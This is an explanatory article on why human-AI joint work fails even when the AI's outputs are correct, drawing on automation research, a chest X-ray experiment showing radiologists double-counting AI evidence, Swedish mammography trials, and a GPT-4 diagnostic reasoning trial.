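# How human-AI collaboration fails when the AI's outputs are accurate

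## What it means for joint work to fail when the AI is right

Human-AI collaboration is work in which a person and an AI system both contribute to one result, such as a diagnosis, a hiring decision or a computer program. One example of how it can go wrong comes from breast screening in Britain's National Health Service, where two people read each mammogram and an arbitration panel reviews the case if local rules call for it (Xi and Golden, 2026, *Improving breast cancer screening workflows with machine learning*). Researchers tested a Google AI system as the second reader on past scans from 50,000 women whose later medical history they could follow. In 93 cases, the AI correctly identified a cancer but the human arbitrators overruled it, according to Coast FM's *How AI can identify breast cancer 'better' than a doctor*. The researchers often attributed this to confusion about the AI's approach.

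A more accurate AI would not have helped in those 93 cases, since its answer was already correct. Nor does simple stubbornness explain the arbitrators' decisions. According to the study's abstract, reprinted by the French Institut national du cancer, arbitration also threw out recalls that the AI had got wrong, and the arrangement with the AI did no worse overall than two human readers, within a 5% margin.

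Joint work fails in this sense when the result would still be bad even if all the AI's outputs were correct. The cause is then how the person and the AI worked together, or how someone set up the work. If correct outputs would have prevented the bad result, the cause was model error.

Hallucination, in which a model presents a false statement as fact, is a different kind of failure because the AI's output is wrong. *Measuring and Mitigating Overreliance to Build Human-Compatible AI* (Ibrahim, Collins and colleagues, 2025) mentions lawyers who filed a court brief containing six cases that a language model had invented. Had the cases been real, this harm would not have occurred. Although the lawyers should have checked, a model that invents fewer cases will cause less of this harm even if lawyers behave exactly as before, but that improvement would not affect the 93 overruled scans.

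The bad result can be a loss of skill rather than a wrong decision. Someone might get every case right for a year with an AI's help and then find that they can no longer do the work without it. This passes the test too, because the loss happened even though the AI's outputs were correct.

### Three meanings of "accurate"

Strictly, an output is accurate if it correctly answers the question someone asked the AI. In practice, people use "accurate" in three ways, and switching between them causes much confusion.

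An AI can be right about a particular case, as it was on the 93 scans. Usually people can confirm this only afterwards, from follow-up or an agreed answer key.

An AI can also be right more often than the person. In the experiment in *Barriers to AI Adoption* (2025), the AI was correct 85% of the time and no individual worker was more accurate, but it was still wrong in roughly one case in seven. When someone makes a bad decision with the help of such an AI, they may have rejected a correct answer or accepted a wrong one. Average accuracy doesn't show which happened, so the results have to be broken down by case.

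Finally, an AI can be right about a question other than the one that matters. Suppose a lender's model estimates very well how likely an applicant is to default on the loan requested, but the loan officer needs to know whether a smaller loan would be safe. Making the model's estimates more accurate would not answer the officer's question. This mismatch can happen because a designer chose the wrong question years earlier, or because the user and the AI never settled what the question was. *The Collaboration Gap in Human-AI Work* (2026) emphasizes the second cause, arguing that joint work fails when the parties cannot establish shared assumptions or repair misunderstandings efficiently, whatever the quality of the outputs.

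### What people lose by following correct advice

Copying correct answers produces correct answers, so it is not obvious what could be wrong with it. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026), a review of how researchers measure reliance, gives the usual definitions of over-reliance as accepting incorrect advice and under-reliance as rejecting correct advice, so by these definitions nobody can over-rely on an AI that is right.

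Fok and Weld (2023), in *In Search of Verifiability*, criticize "outcome-graded" judgments of reliance, which depend on whether the AI turned out to be right. These judgments require hindsight and can be absurd. If two loan applications are identical and the AI makes the same prediction for both, but one borrower repays and the other defaults, relying on the AI counts as appropriate for one application and inappropriate for the other. Fok and Weld prefer to grade the strategy, so reliance is appropriate when people follow the AI in cases where they should expect it to do better than they would. A person who is right 60% of the time does well to defer to an AI that is right 99.999% of the time, even in the rare case where the AI is wrong.

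Judging the strategy also allows for the opposite case, in which someone follows an AI despite having good evidence against its advice and gets a good result by luck. In this wider sense, over-reliance means following the AI when one's own judgement or information would have served better. Under-reliance means rejecting or discounting advice that would have improved the decision.

If an AI is correct on every case, answers the question that matters, and will always be available, then copying its answers does not make the decisions themselves any worse. Losses appear when those conditions no longer fully hold.

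One way joint work fails is that the person's own information goes unused. Fok and Weld give the example of a camera's automatic exposure, which is usually accurate but can err on snowy landscapes. Experienced photographers know this and override it. Someone who always defers because the camera is more accurate overall makes no use of that knowledge and can never do better than the camera. Always deferring also wastes contextual information, meaning relevant facts that the person has and the AI does not, such as something a patient mentioned in the corridor.

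Joint work can also fail when people cannot catch the errors that remain. *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) reports an experiment in which participants saw advice through different interfaces from an AI that was right on 75% of trials. Some groups followed the AI more often than others. Because the AI was mostly right, these groups made more correct decisions and scored higher on appropriate reliance, yet they were no better at telling good advice from bad. The groups differed clearly on trials where the AI was correct (p = .0008) but not detectably on trials where it erred (p = .218). The second result cannot exclude a small difference, but the experiment shows how a rising score can come from compliance alone.

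Joint work can also harm a person's skills. Ibrahim and colleagues distinguish over-reliance, a lapse on a particular occasion, from dependency, a settled pattern of letting the system do one's thinking. Either can occur without the other, and both can lead to deskilling, the loss of a skill the person already had. (This differs from never acquiring the skill, as when an AI does a student's exercises.) The researchers accept that some deskilling hardly matters. Calculators have slowed people's mental arithmetic, but calculators are highly reliable, the skill is narrow and the stakes are usually low. They worry more about language models, partly because the models are not yet reliable across the many abilities they might displace, and partly because people use abilities such as critical thinking to evaluate everything else. Better models would weaken the first reason but not the second.

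### Origins in research on automation

The worry about skill predates language models. In *Ironies of Automation*, Bainbridge (1983) wrote about process plants and flight decks, where engineers were replacing manual control with automatic control. She argued that designers automate what they can and leave the rest to the human operator. In practice, the operator watches the automatic system and takes over when it fails.

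Monitoring an automated process and taking over in an emergency are both harder than they look. Physical skills deteriorate without use, so an experienced operator who has spent years monitoring may be inexperienced at manual control when an emergency comes. Knowledge of the process fades in the same way, and later generations who never run the plant by hand will not acquire it. Even a highly motivated person cannot keep effective visual attention for more than about half an hour on a source where very little happens, and operators do not monitor well once the automation has worked acceptably for a long period. If the computer was installed because human judgement was not good enough, the operator also has no sound basis for deciding which of its decisions to accept. Bainbridge's last irony is that the most successful systems, which rarely need anyone to step in, may need the greatest investment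 in training.

She also noted that a person who follows a computer's instructions gets "no practice in being 'intelligent'". She cited a study in which computer aid made performance worse, because the operators still made the decisions and checking the computer added to their workload.

Parasuraman and Riley (1997) gave the field its standard terms, *misuse* and *disuse*. Misuse is over-reliance on automation, which leads to monitoring failures and biased decisions. Disuse is neglect or underuse of automation, often caused by false alarms. *Trust in Automation* (Lee and See, 2004) illustrates both. The cruise ship *Royal Majesty* drifted off course for 24 hours and ran aground after its navigation system malfunctioned and the crew failed to intervene. In paper mills, some operators rejected automated controllers and so undermined their potential benefit.

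The paper mills easily pass the fixed-output test, but the grounding, taken as a single event, does not, because a working navigation system would have kept the ship on course. The earlier decline in attention may pass if it developed while the system was working properly, as Bainbridge's account would suggest.

People who have been watching a system instead of running it take over badly when it fails, a wider pattern that researchers call the out-of-the-loop problem. Endsley and Kiris (1995) studied it by automating a navigation task with an expert system, a program that reproduces specialist advice. When the expert system failed, slower decisions went together with low situation awareness, a poor grasp of what was going on. They judged the shift from active to passive processing to be the most likely cause of this poor grasp, and judged that the operator's level of control made a major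 difference. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) therefore explored intermediate levels of automation that keep the operator involved. *Ironies of artificial intelligence* (2023) argues that Bainbridge's warnings still hold for AI and adds five new ironies, including one about how hard it is to understand the AI at all.

In most of this older work, the harm occurs when the machine breaks down. With AI advice, a person decides case after case while the system works as intended, and things can still go wrong at several points along the way.

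### Where the work can break

Joint work can fail before the AI produces anything, if the person describes the problem incompletely. The AI's answer may then be correct for that description but useless to the person. In *Quantifying Human-AI Synergy*, Riedl and Weidmann (2026) scored people's prompts for signs that the writer was considering what the AI knew. Moment-to-moment shifts in this perspective-taking predicted the quality of the AI's responses, but people's skill at solving the problems on their own did not.

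Next, the person has to weigh the AI's answer. They can give it too much weight relative to their own information (automation bias) or too little (automation neglect). A subtler mistake is to treat the AI's view and their own as independent evidence when both rest on the same facts (signal dependence neglect). Some causes of misweighting are social. In *Barriers to AI Adoption*, every worker gained from the AI's advice, but they gained less when other people could see how much they relied on it. Among workers who would otherwise have beaten the AI's 85% accuracy, one in four failed to when their reliance was visible.

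Checking an AI's output is separate from weighing it, because a person can have a sensible view of the AI's reliability and still stop looking at the evidence. *The Past and Future of AI Scientists* (2026) lists both the rejection of correct recommendations that people do not understand and a loss of vigilance after repeated accurate outputs as failures. The loss of vigilance gets worse as the AI becomes more accurate.

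Joint work can also fail in the record kept after the decision. A file may contain the right conclusion but not the reasons for it, so the next reader can't question it or adapt it. Requiring people to keep records doesn't ensure that they think about what they record. Bainbridge observed that operators told to keep a log "can write down numbers without noticing what they are". The last place to look for failure is in what the person can do without the AI months later.

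*Toward Resilient Human-AI Collaboration* (Ahmed, Anni and Rony, 2026) divides the risks differently, into four stages (task allocation, interaction, feedback and adoption), and concludes that many failures do not stem from isolated technical deficiencies. Because the paper synthesizes existing literature, it is more useful for classifying failures than for estimating how often each occurs.

### Two baselines and complementarity

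Joint performance is how well the person and the AI do together on the final decision. Judging it requires knowing how well each does alone on the same cases, known as the human-alone and AI-alone baselines. If joint performance beats the human-alone baseline, the AI helped the person. Beating both baselines is complementarity, which many researchers call synergy.

Whether joint work fails can depend on what it is compared with. Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone (2026), in *AutoAnalysis*, pooled 1,955 results from 420 papers on generative AI. People with AI did better than people alone by 0.53 standard deviations. In the 171 results that also included the AI working alone, the combination did 0.35 standard deviations worse than the person or the AI alone, whichever was better. Their 2024 study, mostly of older kinds of AI, found the same pattern in an almost entirely different set of papers.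 In the 2026 analysis, though, results vary enormously between experiments, and AI agents did the searching and data extraction with only small human audits, so the averages are a poor guide to any particular workplace.

When each case has a right and a wrong answer, and the AI gives the same answers whether it works alone or with people, a team that scores below the AI alone must have changed more right answers to wrong ones than wrong answers to right ones. But a team that outscores its AI may still have rejected correct advice on many cases. In a conversation, the AI's answers also depend on what the person types, so accuracy may be lost before the person decides whether to accept an answer.

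Complementarity does occur. In *AI, Take the Wheel* (2026), teams answering questions together got 81.7% right. People alone got slightly more than a third right, and choosing the best AI on the team for each question in hindsight would have given about three quarters. Riedl and Weidmann also found complementarity, using GPT-4o, which is now an old model. People alone answered 55.5% of questions in mathematics, physics and moral reasoning correctly, GPT-4o alone answered 71%, and the two in conversation did better than either. But in an earlier dataset they analysed, where people received advice and could not reply, people gained only where the AI was right, and they captured 21–38% of the improvement available to someone who always knew whose answer to take.

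*Epistemology Gives a Future to Complementarity in Human-AI Interactions* (2026) objects that complementarity is only an after-the-fact measure of relative accuracy, which leaves out other things people want from the collaboration and what it took to achieve the gain. A team could beat both baselines while its junior members learned nothing. Complementarity can also be too strict a standard. Where regulation requires a human decision and the AI performs better than the human, Fok and Weld allow that matching the AI may be a reasonable goal for the team.

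## Radiologists shown chest X-ray predictions better than their own

In *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026) gave 227 professional radiologists chest X-ray predictions from an AI that was more accurate than most of them. They measured how well the radiologists and the AI performed separately and together, so they could see how much of the possible improvement the radiologists achieved. The radiologists moved their own estimates towards the AI's, but on average they became no more accurate. The study first appeared as a working paper in 2023, and the current version dates from August 2026.

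The AI gave a probability for each condition instead of a yes or no. It was accurate only on average, and the radiologists judged some kinds of cases better without it. Agarwal and colleagues also estimated how the radiologists combined the AI's evidence with their own, which helps explain why they didn't improve as much as the AI's accuracy would suggest.

### The experiment

The cases came from 324 past patients of Stanford University's healthcare system. For each patient, the radiologist moved a slider to give the probability that a condition was present, then said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up. The main analysis covers two broad findings: airspace opacity (a white area where something other than air fills part of the lung) and an abnormality of the heart or the central part of the chest.

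Agarwal and colleagues showed radiologists chest X-rays in four conditions: alone, with the AI's predictions, with the patient's clinical history, or with both. The history contained the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results. The AI, a 2019 neural network called CheXpert, was trained on 224,316 chest X-rays and used only the image, so the history gave radiologists contextual information that the AI lacked. This information can settle questions that the image leaves open, such as whether a white patch is fluid, pus or blood. If the patient has had a persistent cough, pneumonia and therefore pus are likely. Without a cough, the patch is more likely to be blood, and cancer becomes a more likely cause.

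The researchers used three designs because each had a weakness that another could cover.

- In the first, 159 radiologists each read 60 patients, 15 in each condition, and never saw the same patient twice. This compares averages well but can't show how one person's view of one patient changes when the AI's prediction appears.
- In the second, 33 radiologists read the same 60 patients in all four conditions, over four sessions at least two weeks apart so that they would forget earlier readings. An AI prediction from an earlier session had no visible pull on later estimates, which suggests that the gap was long enough.
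- In the third, 35 radiologists read 50 patients without the AI and then again with it. Nobody could remember a prediction they had not yet seen, but this design cannot separate the effect of the AI from the effect of a second look.

Before starting, the radiologists read about the AI's record against other radiologists, looked at 50 example X-rays with its output, and had to answer comprehension questions correctly. In a survey at the end, only 16% thought the AI was inaccurate. Offering some of them a $120 bonus for accuracy made no detectable difference. They did about as well as the radiologists who had originally read the same X-rays at Stanford, so they don't seem to have been a weak group.

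The researchers scored the answers against the judgments of five chest specialists at Mount Sinai, each with at least ten years' experience, who read every case with its clinical history. A condition counted as present if the average of the five specialists' probabilities for it was above 50%.

### Gains and losses that cancel out

The AUC, a common measure of diagnostic accuracy, is the chance that a reader gives a higher probability to a randomly chosen patient with the condition than to one without it. Guessing scores 0.5 and perfect ranking scores 1. The AI scored 0.85, better than 78% of the radiologists. The best statistical combination of the AI's prediction and the radiologist's own estimate scored 0.88, so the two together could have done better than either alone from the information available.

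Seeing the AI's predictions did not measurably improve the radiologists' accuracy, although it moved their probability estimates 18.3% closer to the AI's. Their distance from the specialists' standard averaged 0.226 on a scale from 0 to 1. With the AI, it grew by 0.003, which is indistinguishable from no change given the standard error of 0.004. Clinical history brought them 4.0% closer to the standard. Radiologists also took about 4% longer when they used the AI.

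The average combines two opposite effects. When the AI put the probability of a condition below 20%, seeing that prediction brought radiologists closer to the standard. When its prediction fell in the middle of the range, they ended up further from the standard and made more wrong treatment decisions. The effect also depended on what the radiologist thought without the AI. Radiologists who had been unsure did better with the AI's prediction, while those who had been confident that the condition was absent did worse.

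These losses are hard to explain if the radiologists reasoned correctly. Someone who knows how informative a prediction is can always ignore it, so seeing it should never make their judgments worse on average, whatever range the prediction falls in.

The apparent size of the overall effect depends somewhat on the measure. Martin (2026), in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI*, looked again at the same 227 radiologists, using all 15 findings for which the AI gave predictions and counting only whether each estimate fell on the right side of 50%. Accuracy rose from 90.09% without the AI to 90.61% with it. Among radiologists of similar accuracy, those whose confidence better matched their accuracy gained more. This correlation doesn't show that training people to judge their own accuracy would help, but it fits the idea that people need to know how reliable their own judgment is to use advice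 well.

### How the radiologists combined the evidence

To find out how the radiologists used the predictions, Agarwal and colleagues compared their assessments with Bayes' rule, the standard rule for updating a belief on new evidence. The rule is simplest in odds, which are the probability that a condition is present divided by the probability that it is absent. A 60% probability is odds of 0.6/0.4, or 1.5. Bayes' rule multiplies the old odds by the strength of the new evidence to give the new odds. That strength is called the likelihood ratio, and it is how many times as probable the evidence is if the condition is present as if it is absent.

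Real people may give either part too much or too little weight. The researchers therefore used a more flexible equation, which the economist David Grether introduced in 1980:

log(final odds) = b × log(likelihood ratio of the AI's prediction) + d × log(own odds)

Here b is the weight the radiologist gives to the AI's evidence, and d is the weight they give to their own. A correct reasoner has b = 1 and d = 1. Automation neglect means b is smaller than d, and automation bias means b is larger than d.

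Signal dependence neglect means using the wrong likelihood ratio for the AI's prediction, whatever the weights. The radiologist and the AI use the same X-ray, so the prediction partly repeats what the radiologist has already seen. The correct ratio accounts for what the radiologist already knows. A radiologist with signal dependence neglect instead uses the ratio that would apply if the prediction were the only evidence, and so counts the shared information twice.

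The researchers estimated the weights from the second and third designs, in which each radiologist assessed the same patient with and without the AI. Of the three versions of the equation they fitted, the one in which radiologists treat the AI's evidence as independent of their own fitted far better than the two that allow for the overlap. Its estimates were b = 0.26 and d = 0.88. The radiologists gave the AI's evidence about a quarter of full weight, but did not adjust for the part of it they had already counted in their own.

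The evidence for double-counting looks firmer than the estimated size of the automation neglect. When the researchers adjusted the radiologists' estimates so that a stated 30% matched how often the condition was present by the specialists' standard, the weights came out nearly equal, at 0.60 and 0.64, and most of the automation neglect disappeared. The version with double-counting still fitted much better than the other two, although all three fitted worse than before.

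### Why neglect alone is harmless and ignored overlap is not

Suppose a radiologist gives their own evidence its proper weight (d = 1) and allows for the overlap, but gives the AI too little weight. The AI's prediction then moves them in the right direction but not far enough. If this partial shift takes them across the threshold for treatment, the full shift would have done so too, so a correct reasoner would also change every decision that the AI changes. The radiologist misses some improvements but never makes a worse decision, given the evidence, than they would have made alone. Agarwal and colleagues prove this for every strength of evidence and every threshold.

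The proof requires d to be exactly 1. If d is 0.88, radiologists discount their own evidence simply because the AI is there. A radiologist's own odds of 2.1 would shrink to about 1.92 even if the AI's prediction added nothing, so one who treats at odds of 2 would wrongly decide not to treat. The researchers consider 0.88 close enough to 1 to ignore this problem.

A radiologist who ignores the overlap can adjust their estimate too far or, especially when the AI's prediction is middling, in the wrong direction. Suppose 15% of patients have a condition and the AI gives a probability of 30%. Taken alone, this prediction is evidence for the condition. But a radiologist who has already seen a marked shadow on the X-ray would expect a much higher prediction if the shadow were real disease. For that radiologist, 30% is a reason to lower their estimate, but if they ignore the overlap, they will raise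 it.

The data fit this account. Agarwal and colleagues sorted the radiologists' assessments by comparing the likelihood ratio that ignores the overlap with the one that allows for it.

| How the ratio that ignores the overlap compares with the correct one | Share of assessments | Change in distance from the standard when radiologists saw the AI's prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Same direction, no stronger | 25.1% | 0.095 closer |
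| Same direction, but stronger | 52.4% | 0.032 further away |
| Opposite direction | 22.5% | 0.042 further away |

Theory predicts the gain in the first row and the loss in the last, and allows either in the middle row. The average change, weighted by how common the three groups are, is about 0.002, or almost nothing, because smaller losses on the rest of the assessments offset a large gain on a quarter of them.

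### A worked example

A single case shows how this can turn a right decision into a wrong one. A radiologist's own odds that a condition is present are 1.5. They recommend treatment if the odds are above 2, which is the right threshold for someone who thinks an unnecessary treatment is twice as bad as a missed condition. (The radiologists in the study leaned the other way, typically behaving as if a false alarm were half as bad as a miss.)

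The AI then gives a prediction that is three times as probable if the condition is present as if it is absent, so its likelihood ratio, taken alone, is 3. But the AI's prediction rose mostly because of the same shadow that the radiologist has already taken into account. Given that shadow, the ratio is only 1.2. d is 1 throughout the table.

| Reasoner | Calculation | Final odds | Treats? |
|---|---|---|---|
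| Radiologist without the AI | 1.5 | 1.5 | No |
| Correct reasoner | 1.5 × 1.2 | 1.8 | No |
| Neglects the AI (b = 0.5) but allows for the overlap | 1.5 × √1.2 | 1.6 | No |
| Neglects the AI (b = 0.5) and ignores the overlap | 1.5 × √3 | 2.6 | Yes, wrongly |
| Gives the AI full weight and ignores the overlap | 1.5 × 3 | 4.5 | Yes, wrongly |

The AI made no error in this case, because a ratio of 3 correctly describes its prediction taken alone. The radiologist would also have decided correctly without the AI's prediction.

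The last row shows why persuading people to trust the AI more may not fix the problem. Neglect partly offsets the double-counting. With b at 0.26, as in the study, the final odds would be just under 2 and the radiologist would narrowly avoid the mistake. Training that raised b without addressing the overlap would make this case worse, although it would help where the AI adds mostly new evidence.

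### Sending each case to the radiologist or the AI

If radiologists combine the evidence badly, showing them the AI's prediction may not be the best way to use it. Agarwal and colleagues looked for the best rule for assigning each case, based on the AI's prediction, to the AI alone, a radiologist alone, or a radiologist who can see the prediction. The best rule minimises the cost of wrong decisions plus the cost of the radiologist's time, which the researchers put at $10 a case whether or not the radiologist sees the prediction.

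When the AI's prediction is close to zero, seeing it helps the radiologist, but the AI alone does better and takes none of the radiologist's time. When the prediction is in the middle of the range, the radiologist working without it does better than either the AI alone or the two together. The pair is therefore the best choice in few cases.

The division of cases depends on the cost of missing a condition. For airspace opacity, the AI should decide almost every case if a miss costs less than $100. As the cost rises, radiologists should take on more cases, up to 51%, and read most of those without the AI. The arrangement with the fewest costly errors also saves about $4.90 of radiologist time per case compared with a radiologist reading everything alone.

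The best rule would be quite different if the radiologists reasoned correctly. As the cost of a miss rose above $100, the rule would send a rapidly growing share of cases to the radiologist and the AI together. Even at $10,000 a miss, the AI would decide 21% of cases alone, because the radiologist would only agree with it. The advice to keep the two apart therefore comes from how these radiologists reasoned, and the researchers say it applies unless someone can correct their mistakes.

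The calculation also treats one condition at a time, although a patient may have several. It assumes that radiologists would read the cases sent to them as they did in the experiment, but a radiologist who knows that the AI has already removed the easy cases might expect more disease and read differently.

In an interview for *Research Shows Human-AI Shortcomings–and How to Fix Them* (Krass, 2025), Alex Moehring, one of the researchers, suggested two ways to make human-AI collaboration worthwhile. One is to train people to combine several pieces of uncertain information, which he called a hard task. The other is to train the AI to concentrate on information the person isn't already using. In the equation, the AI's likelihood ratio would then be the same whether or not one allowed for the radiologist's view, so ignoring the overlap would do no harm. Such an AI might score worse on its own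 than one trained only for accuracy.

### How far the result reaches

The standard is the consensus of five specialists, which may be wrong about a patient. The researchers had little choice, because many chest conditions have no definitive test. An enlarged heart, for example, can be confirmed only by imaging, surgery or autopsy. Where definitive tests exist, doctors order them mainly for patients they already suspect are ill. Still, a panel reading the same images can't correct a mistake that everyone reading them tends to make. In more than a quarter of cases, the five specialists did not clearly favor either answer.

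The claim that the AI beat most radiologists depends a great deal on the choice of standard. When Agarwal and colleagues replaced the five specialists with the average of the other participants, the AI beat only 43% of the radiologists, or 48% if the participants setting the standard had seen only the X-ray. Some drop is unsurprising, since participants may share habits that the AI lacks. But the case for letting the AI decide alone depends heavily on the specialists being better judges than the participants.

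The lack of an average benefit depends less on the choice of standard. Under the alternative standards, the effect of the AI ranged from a slight improvement of 0.006 to a worsening of 0.019, so none showed a large gain. The researchers report that, under these standards too, confident predictions helped radiologists and uncertain ones harmed their performance.

Some of the harm from middling predictions may have come from numbers that were too high. In the first design, the AI's predictions averaged about 31%, while the specialists' standard counted only about 15% of cases as positive for the two main findings. The AUC would not reveal this problem, because it measures whether the AI ranks patients correctly, not whether a condition is present in 30% of the cases to which the AI gives 30%. If radiologists took the numbers at face value, this part of the harm would be model error, because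 better-adjusted numbers would remove it. Agarwal and colleagues leave open whether the radiologists reasoned badly or reasoned well from a mistaken idea of what the predictions meant.

CheXpert is also old. A newer model would probably give radiologists fewer of the harmful, middling predictions. If it could also read the clinical notes, radiologists would have less information to add, and there would be less reason to send uncertain cases to a person. The study's percentages are therefore a poor guide to current systems, but its argument about overlap is more likely to apply to them. The study includes a proof that anyone who ignores the overlap can be worse off with advice for some combinations of evidence, and the proof doesn't depend on how accurate the AI is. A more accurate model reading the same image might overlap with the radiologist even more.

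A remaining concern is that the participants lacked practice with the AI. About 60% had used AI in radiology before, but they were new to this tool. Those in the second design each made 120 readings with the AI over four sessions, and its effect on their accuracy did not improve from one session to the next. However, 120 readings is far less practice than a working radiologist would get in a year.

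Radiologists seem to accept more of an AI's findings as they use it longer. *Human-AI Collaboration in Radiology* (Goldsmith-Pinkham, 2026) followed nearly 400 radiologists through more than 100,000 scans as a hospital system introduced an AI that detects pulmonary embolism, a blood clot in the lungs. The radiologists rejected 30% of the clots that the AI flagged when it was first introduced, and 12% by the second year.

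More agreement with the AI doesn't necessarily mean better judgement, however. The radiologists may have learned when the AI was right, or they may have stopped questioning its findings. Patient deaths did not change. Some patients had another scan within 30 days of a radiologist diagnosing a clot that the AI had not flagged. In 54% of these cases, the radiologist and the AI agreed that the later scan showed no clot. The radiologist may have been wrong to overrule the AI, or treatment may have cleared the clot between scans.

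### Breast screening in Sweden

Radiologists working with AI did much better in MASAI (Mammography Screening with Artificial Intelligence), a Swedish breast screening trial. Between April 2021 and December 2022, researchers randomly assigned 105,934 women to either AI-supported reading or standard reading by two radiologists without AI.

The trial's final results appeared in January 2026 in *Interval cancer, sensitivity, and specificity comparing AI-supported mammography screening* (Gommers, Hernström and colleagues, 2026). Screening caught 80.5% of cancers with AI and 73.8% without it, and correctly cleared 98.5% of the women without cancer in both groups. The main question was whether AI-supported reading would lead to more interval cancers, which are missed at screening and diagnosed only later. There were 1.55 interval cancers per 1,000 women with AI and 1.76 without. The trial met its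 aim of ruling out an increase of 20% or more, but the difference was too small to show that AI reduces interval cancers.

*Screening performance and characteristics of breast cancer* (Hernström, Josefsson and colleagues, 2025), an earlier report on the same women, shows that radiologists found 76 more cancers with AI than without it (338 versus 262, or 6.4 versus 5.0 per 1,000 women). They also called back 83 more women for further tests (1,110 versus 1,027). Pathology reports confirmed the cancers, which is a much firmer standard than a panel's opinion. The radiologists using AI did 44.2% fewer readings.

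Those savings came from how the trial divided the work (Lång, Josefsson and colleagues, *Artificial intelligence-supported screen reading versus standard double reading*). The AI, a commercial system called Transpara, gave each mammogram a risk score from 1 to 10, with about a tenth of mammograms at each score. One radiologist read each mammogram scored 1 to 9, and two read each one scored 10.

The radiologists could see the risk score from the start. For scores of 8 and above, the AI also marked suspicious areas, but the radiologists switched the marks on only after reading the mammogram without them. For the riskiest 1% of mammograms, they were told to call the woman back unless the AI's finding was obviously a false alarm. The same 16 radiologists read scans for both groups and rolled a die before each session to decide which group to read, so the difference is unlikely to come from one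 group having better radiologists.

Radiologists had less to weigh in this arrangement than in the chest X-ray experiment. The number of people who read a scan depended on its score, and radiologists had a rule for how to treat the highest scores. They also read first without the marks, which gave them a chance to form their own view of the image. Any of these features may have limited the mistakes that Agarwal and colleagues found, but the trial compared the whole arrangement with reading without AI, so it cannot show which parts helped.

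The trial also doesn't show that the radiologists made the best use of the AI. No group had its scans read by the AI alone, so we can't tell whether radiologists using the AI did better than the AI would have done by itself. The trial differs from the chest study in more than workflow. Its radiologists were looking for one disease, and the developers had trained the AI partly on biopsy-confirmed cancers, including some that radiologists had missed on earlier scans.

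Other mammography studies suggest that more than one arrangement can work. *Ten Years of Artificial Intelligence in Screening Mammography*, a systematic review, includes a Korean study in which a single radiologist read each scan. With AI support, radiologists found 5.70 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.01 without it, with no significant change in how many women they called back. The study was not randomised, but it suggests that simply showing radiologists the AI's output can help in this task. *AI software as a third reader in breast cancer screening* describes a Swedish study, ScreenTrustCAD, in which the AI acted as a separate reader and the radiologists did not see its results. One radiologist plus the AI found at least about as many cancers as two radiologists. This arrangement is closer to the separation that Agarwal and colleagues recommend.

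*Performance across different versions of an artificial intelligence model for screen-reading* compares the mammography AI used in the MASAI trial with a newer version on past scans. The newer version gave the top score to 93.5% of the cancers that screening had found, up from 87.1%. For interval cancers, which screening had missed, the share stayed at about 45%. Under MASAI's rules, the newer version would therefore send more of the detectable cancers to two radiologists, but few more of the cancers that are hardest to see.

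Sánchez (2026), in *Augmentation or erosion?*, points out that none of the MASAI reports measured overdiagnosis (the detection of cancers that would never have caused harm) or deaths from breast cancer. The review also suggests that AI's benefit depends on the kind of task. AI improved clinicians' performance in trials where they had to find something specific, such as a tumour on a scan or a growth in the bowel, but not in the one randomised trial of open-ended diagnosis, in which physicians had access to GPT-4.

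## Doctors diagnosing with a chatbot that outscored them

Diagnosing a patient from a written case is a more open task than adjusting a probability on a slider, because doctors have to think of the possible conditions themselves. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo and colleagues, 2024) tested whether GPT-4 helped doctors do this. Doctors with GPT-4 scored a median of 76% per case, compared with 74% for doctors without it. When the researchers gave GPT-4 the same cases themselves, it scored 92%.

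The 50 doctors worked in the United States, nearly all in internal medicine, and about half were still in specialist training. In late 2023, the researchers randomly gave half of them access to GPT-4. Both groups could use their normal resources, such as Google or the medical reference UpToDate. Each doctor had an hour for up to six cases, which described real patients' histories, examinations and test results. The cases were unpublished, so GPT-4 could not have learned the answers in training.

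For each case, the doctor named three possible diagnoses, listed the findings for and against each, chose the most likely one and proposed up to three next steps. Graders marked the answers without knowing who had used GPT-4. Of the 19 points, 15 were for the possible diagnoses and the evidence about them, and only 2 were for the final diagnosis. GPT-4's 92% therefore mostly reflects how well it listed diagnoses and evidence, not the share of patients it diagnosed correctly. Some of its lead may have come from listing evidence more fully than a doctor with limited time.

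The estimated benefit of access to GPT-4 was 2 percentage points, with a 95% confidence interval from −4 to 8. That interval includes a modest benefit but excludes one as large as the 16 points by which GPT-4 alone outscored the doctors without it. The 16-point lead is also uncertain (2 to 30 points), because GPT-4 alone was tested in three runs through six cases.

### Why a chatbot's answer is harder to use than a number

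In the X-ray experiment, every radiologist who saw the AI's output for a scan saw the same numbers. A chatbot's answer depends on how the doctor describes the case, and it can vary even for the same description. Hunton, The and Ilgen (2026), in *The arc of uncertainty across clinicians' interactions with AI*, add that chatbots word their answers confidently even when the model is uncertain. Doctors also consult the chatbot in private, so no colleague is there to look doubtful or ask a follow-up question. Hunton and colleagues worry that doctors may feel a question is settled when it isn't.

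The doctor then has to read the chatbot's argument, compare it with a diagnosis they may already favour, and decide whether to change their mind. A low score could mean that the doctor ignored a correct answer or asked a question that produced a poor one.

GPT-4's 92% isn't enough to tell which of these happened, because the researchers got that score with a prompt they had written and refined using published advice. The prompt included the whole case and the questions to answer, and other doctors had already collected the patient's history and picked out the findings worth reporting. GPT-4 scored 92% with all that help, and the doctors in the trial may have seen worse answers.

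### How the doctors used GPT-4

One proposed explanation is that doctors treated GPT-4 like a search engine and gave it too little information. Siden, Kerman and colleagues (2025), in *A typology of physician input approaches to using AI chatbots*, checked this against the chat logs from Goh's trial. They sorted 95 completed cases by whether the doctor had pasted in the whole case, pasted in parts of it, summarised it or typed short queries. They expected doctors who entered more information to score higher, but scores were no better with any one approach than with the others.

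In interviews, doctors gave reasons for entering less than the full case. One assumed that a whole case would overwhelm ChatGPT, and another disliked the feeling of "outsourcing all of my thinking". A doctor who had tried entering both full cases and summaries noticed that the chatbot picked up details from the full case that the doctor had glossed over in the summary.

The logs are evidence against the search-engine explanation, but they don't rule it out. Doctors chose how to use the chatbot, and if they pasted in whole cases mainly when they were stuck, their scores could understate the benefit of doing so. Siden and colleagues also did not check whether the chatbot's replies were correct. Still, if missing information were the main problem, the doctors who pasted in whole cases should have come closer to GPT-4's own score.

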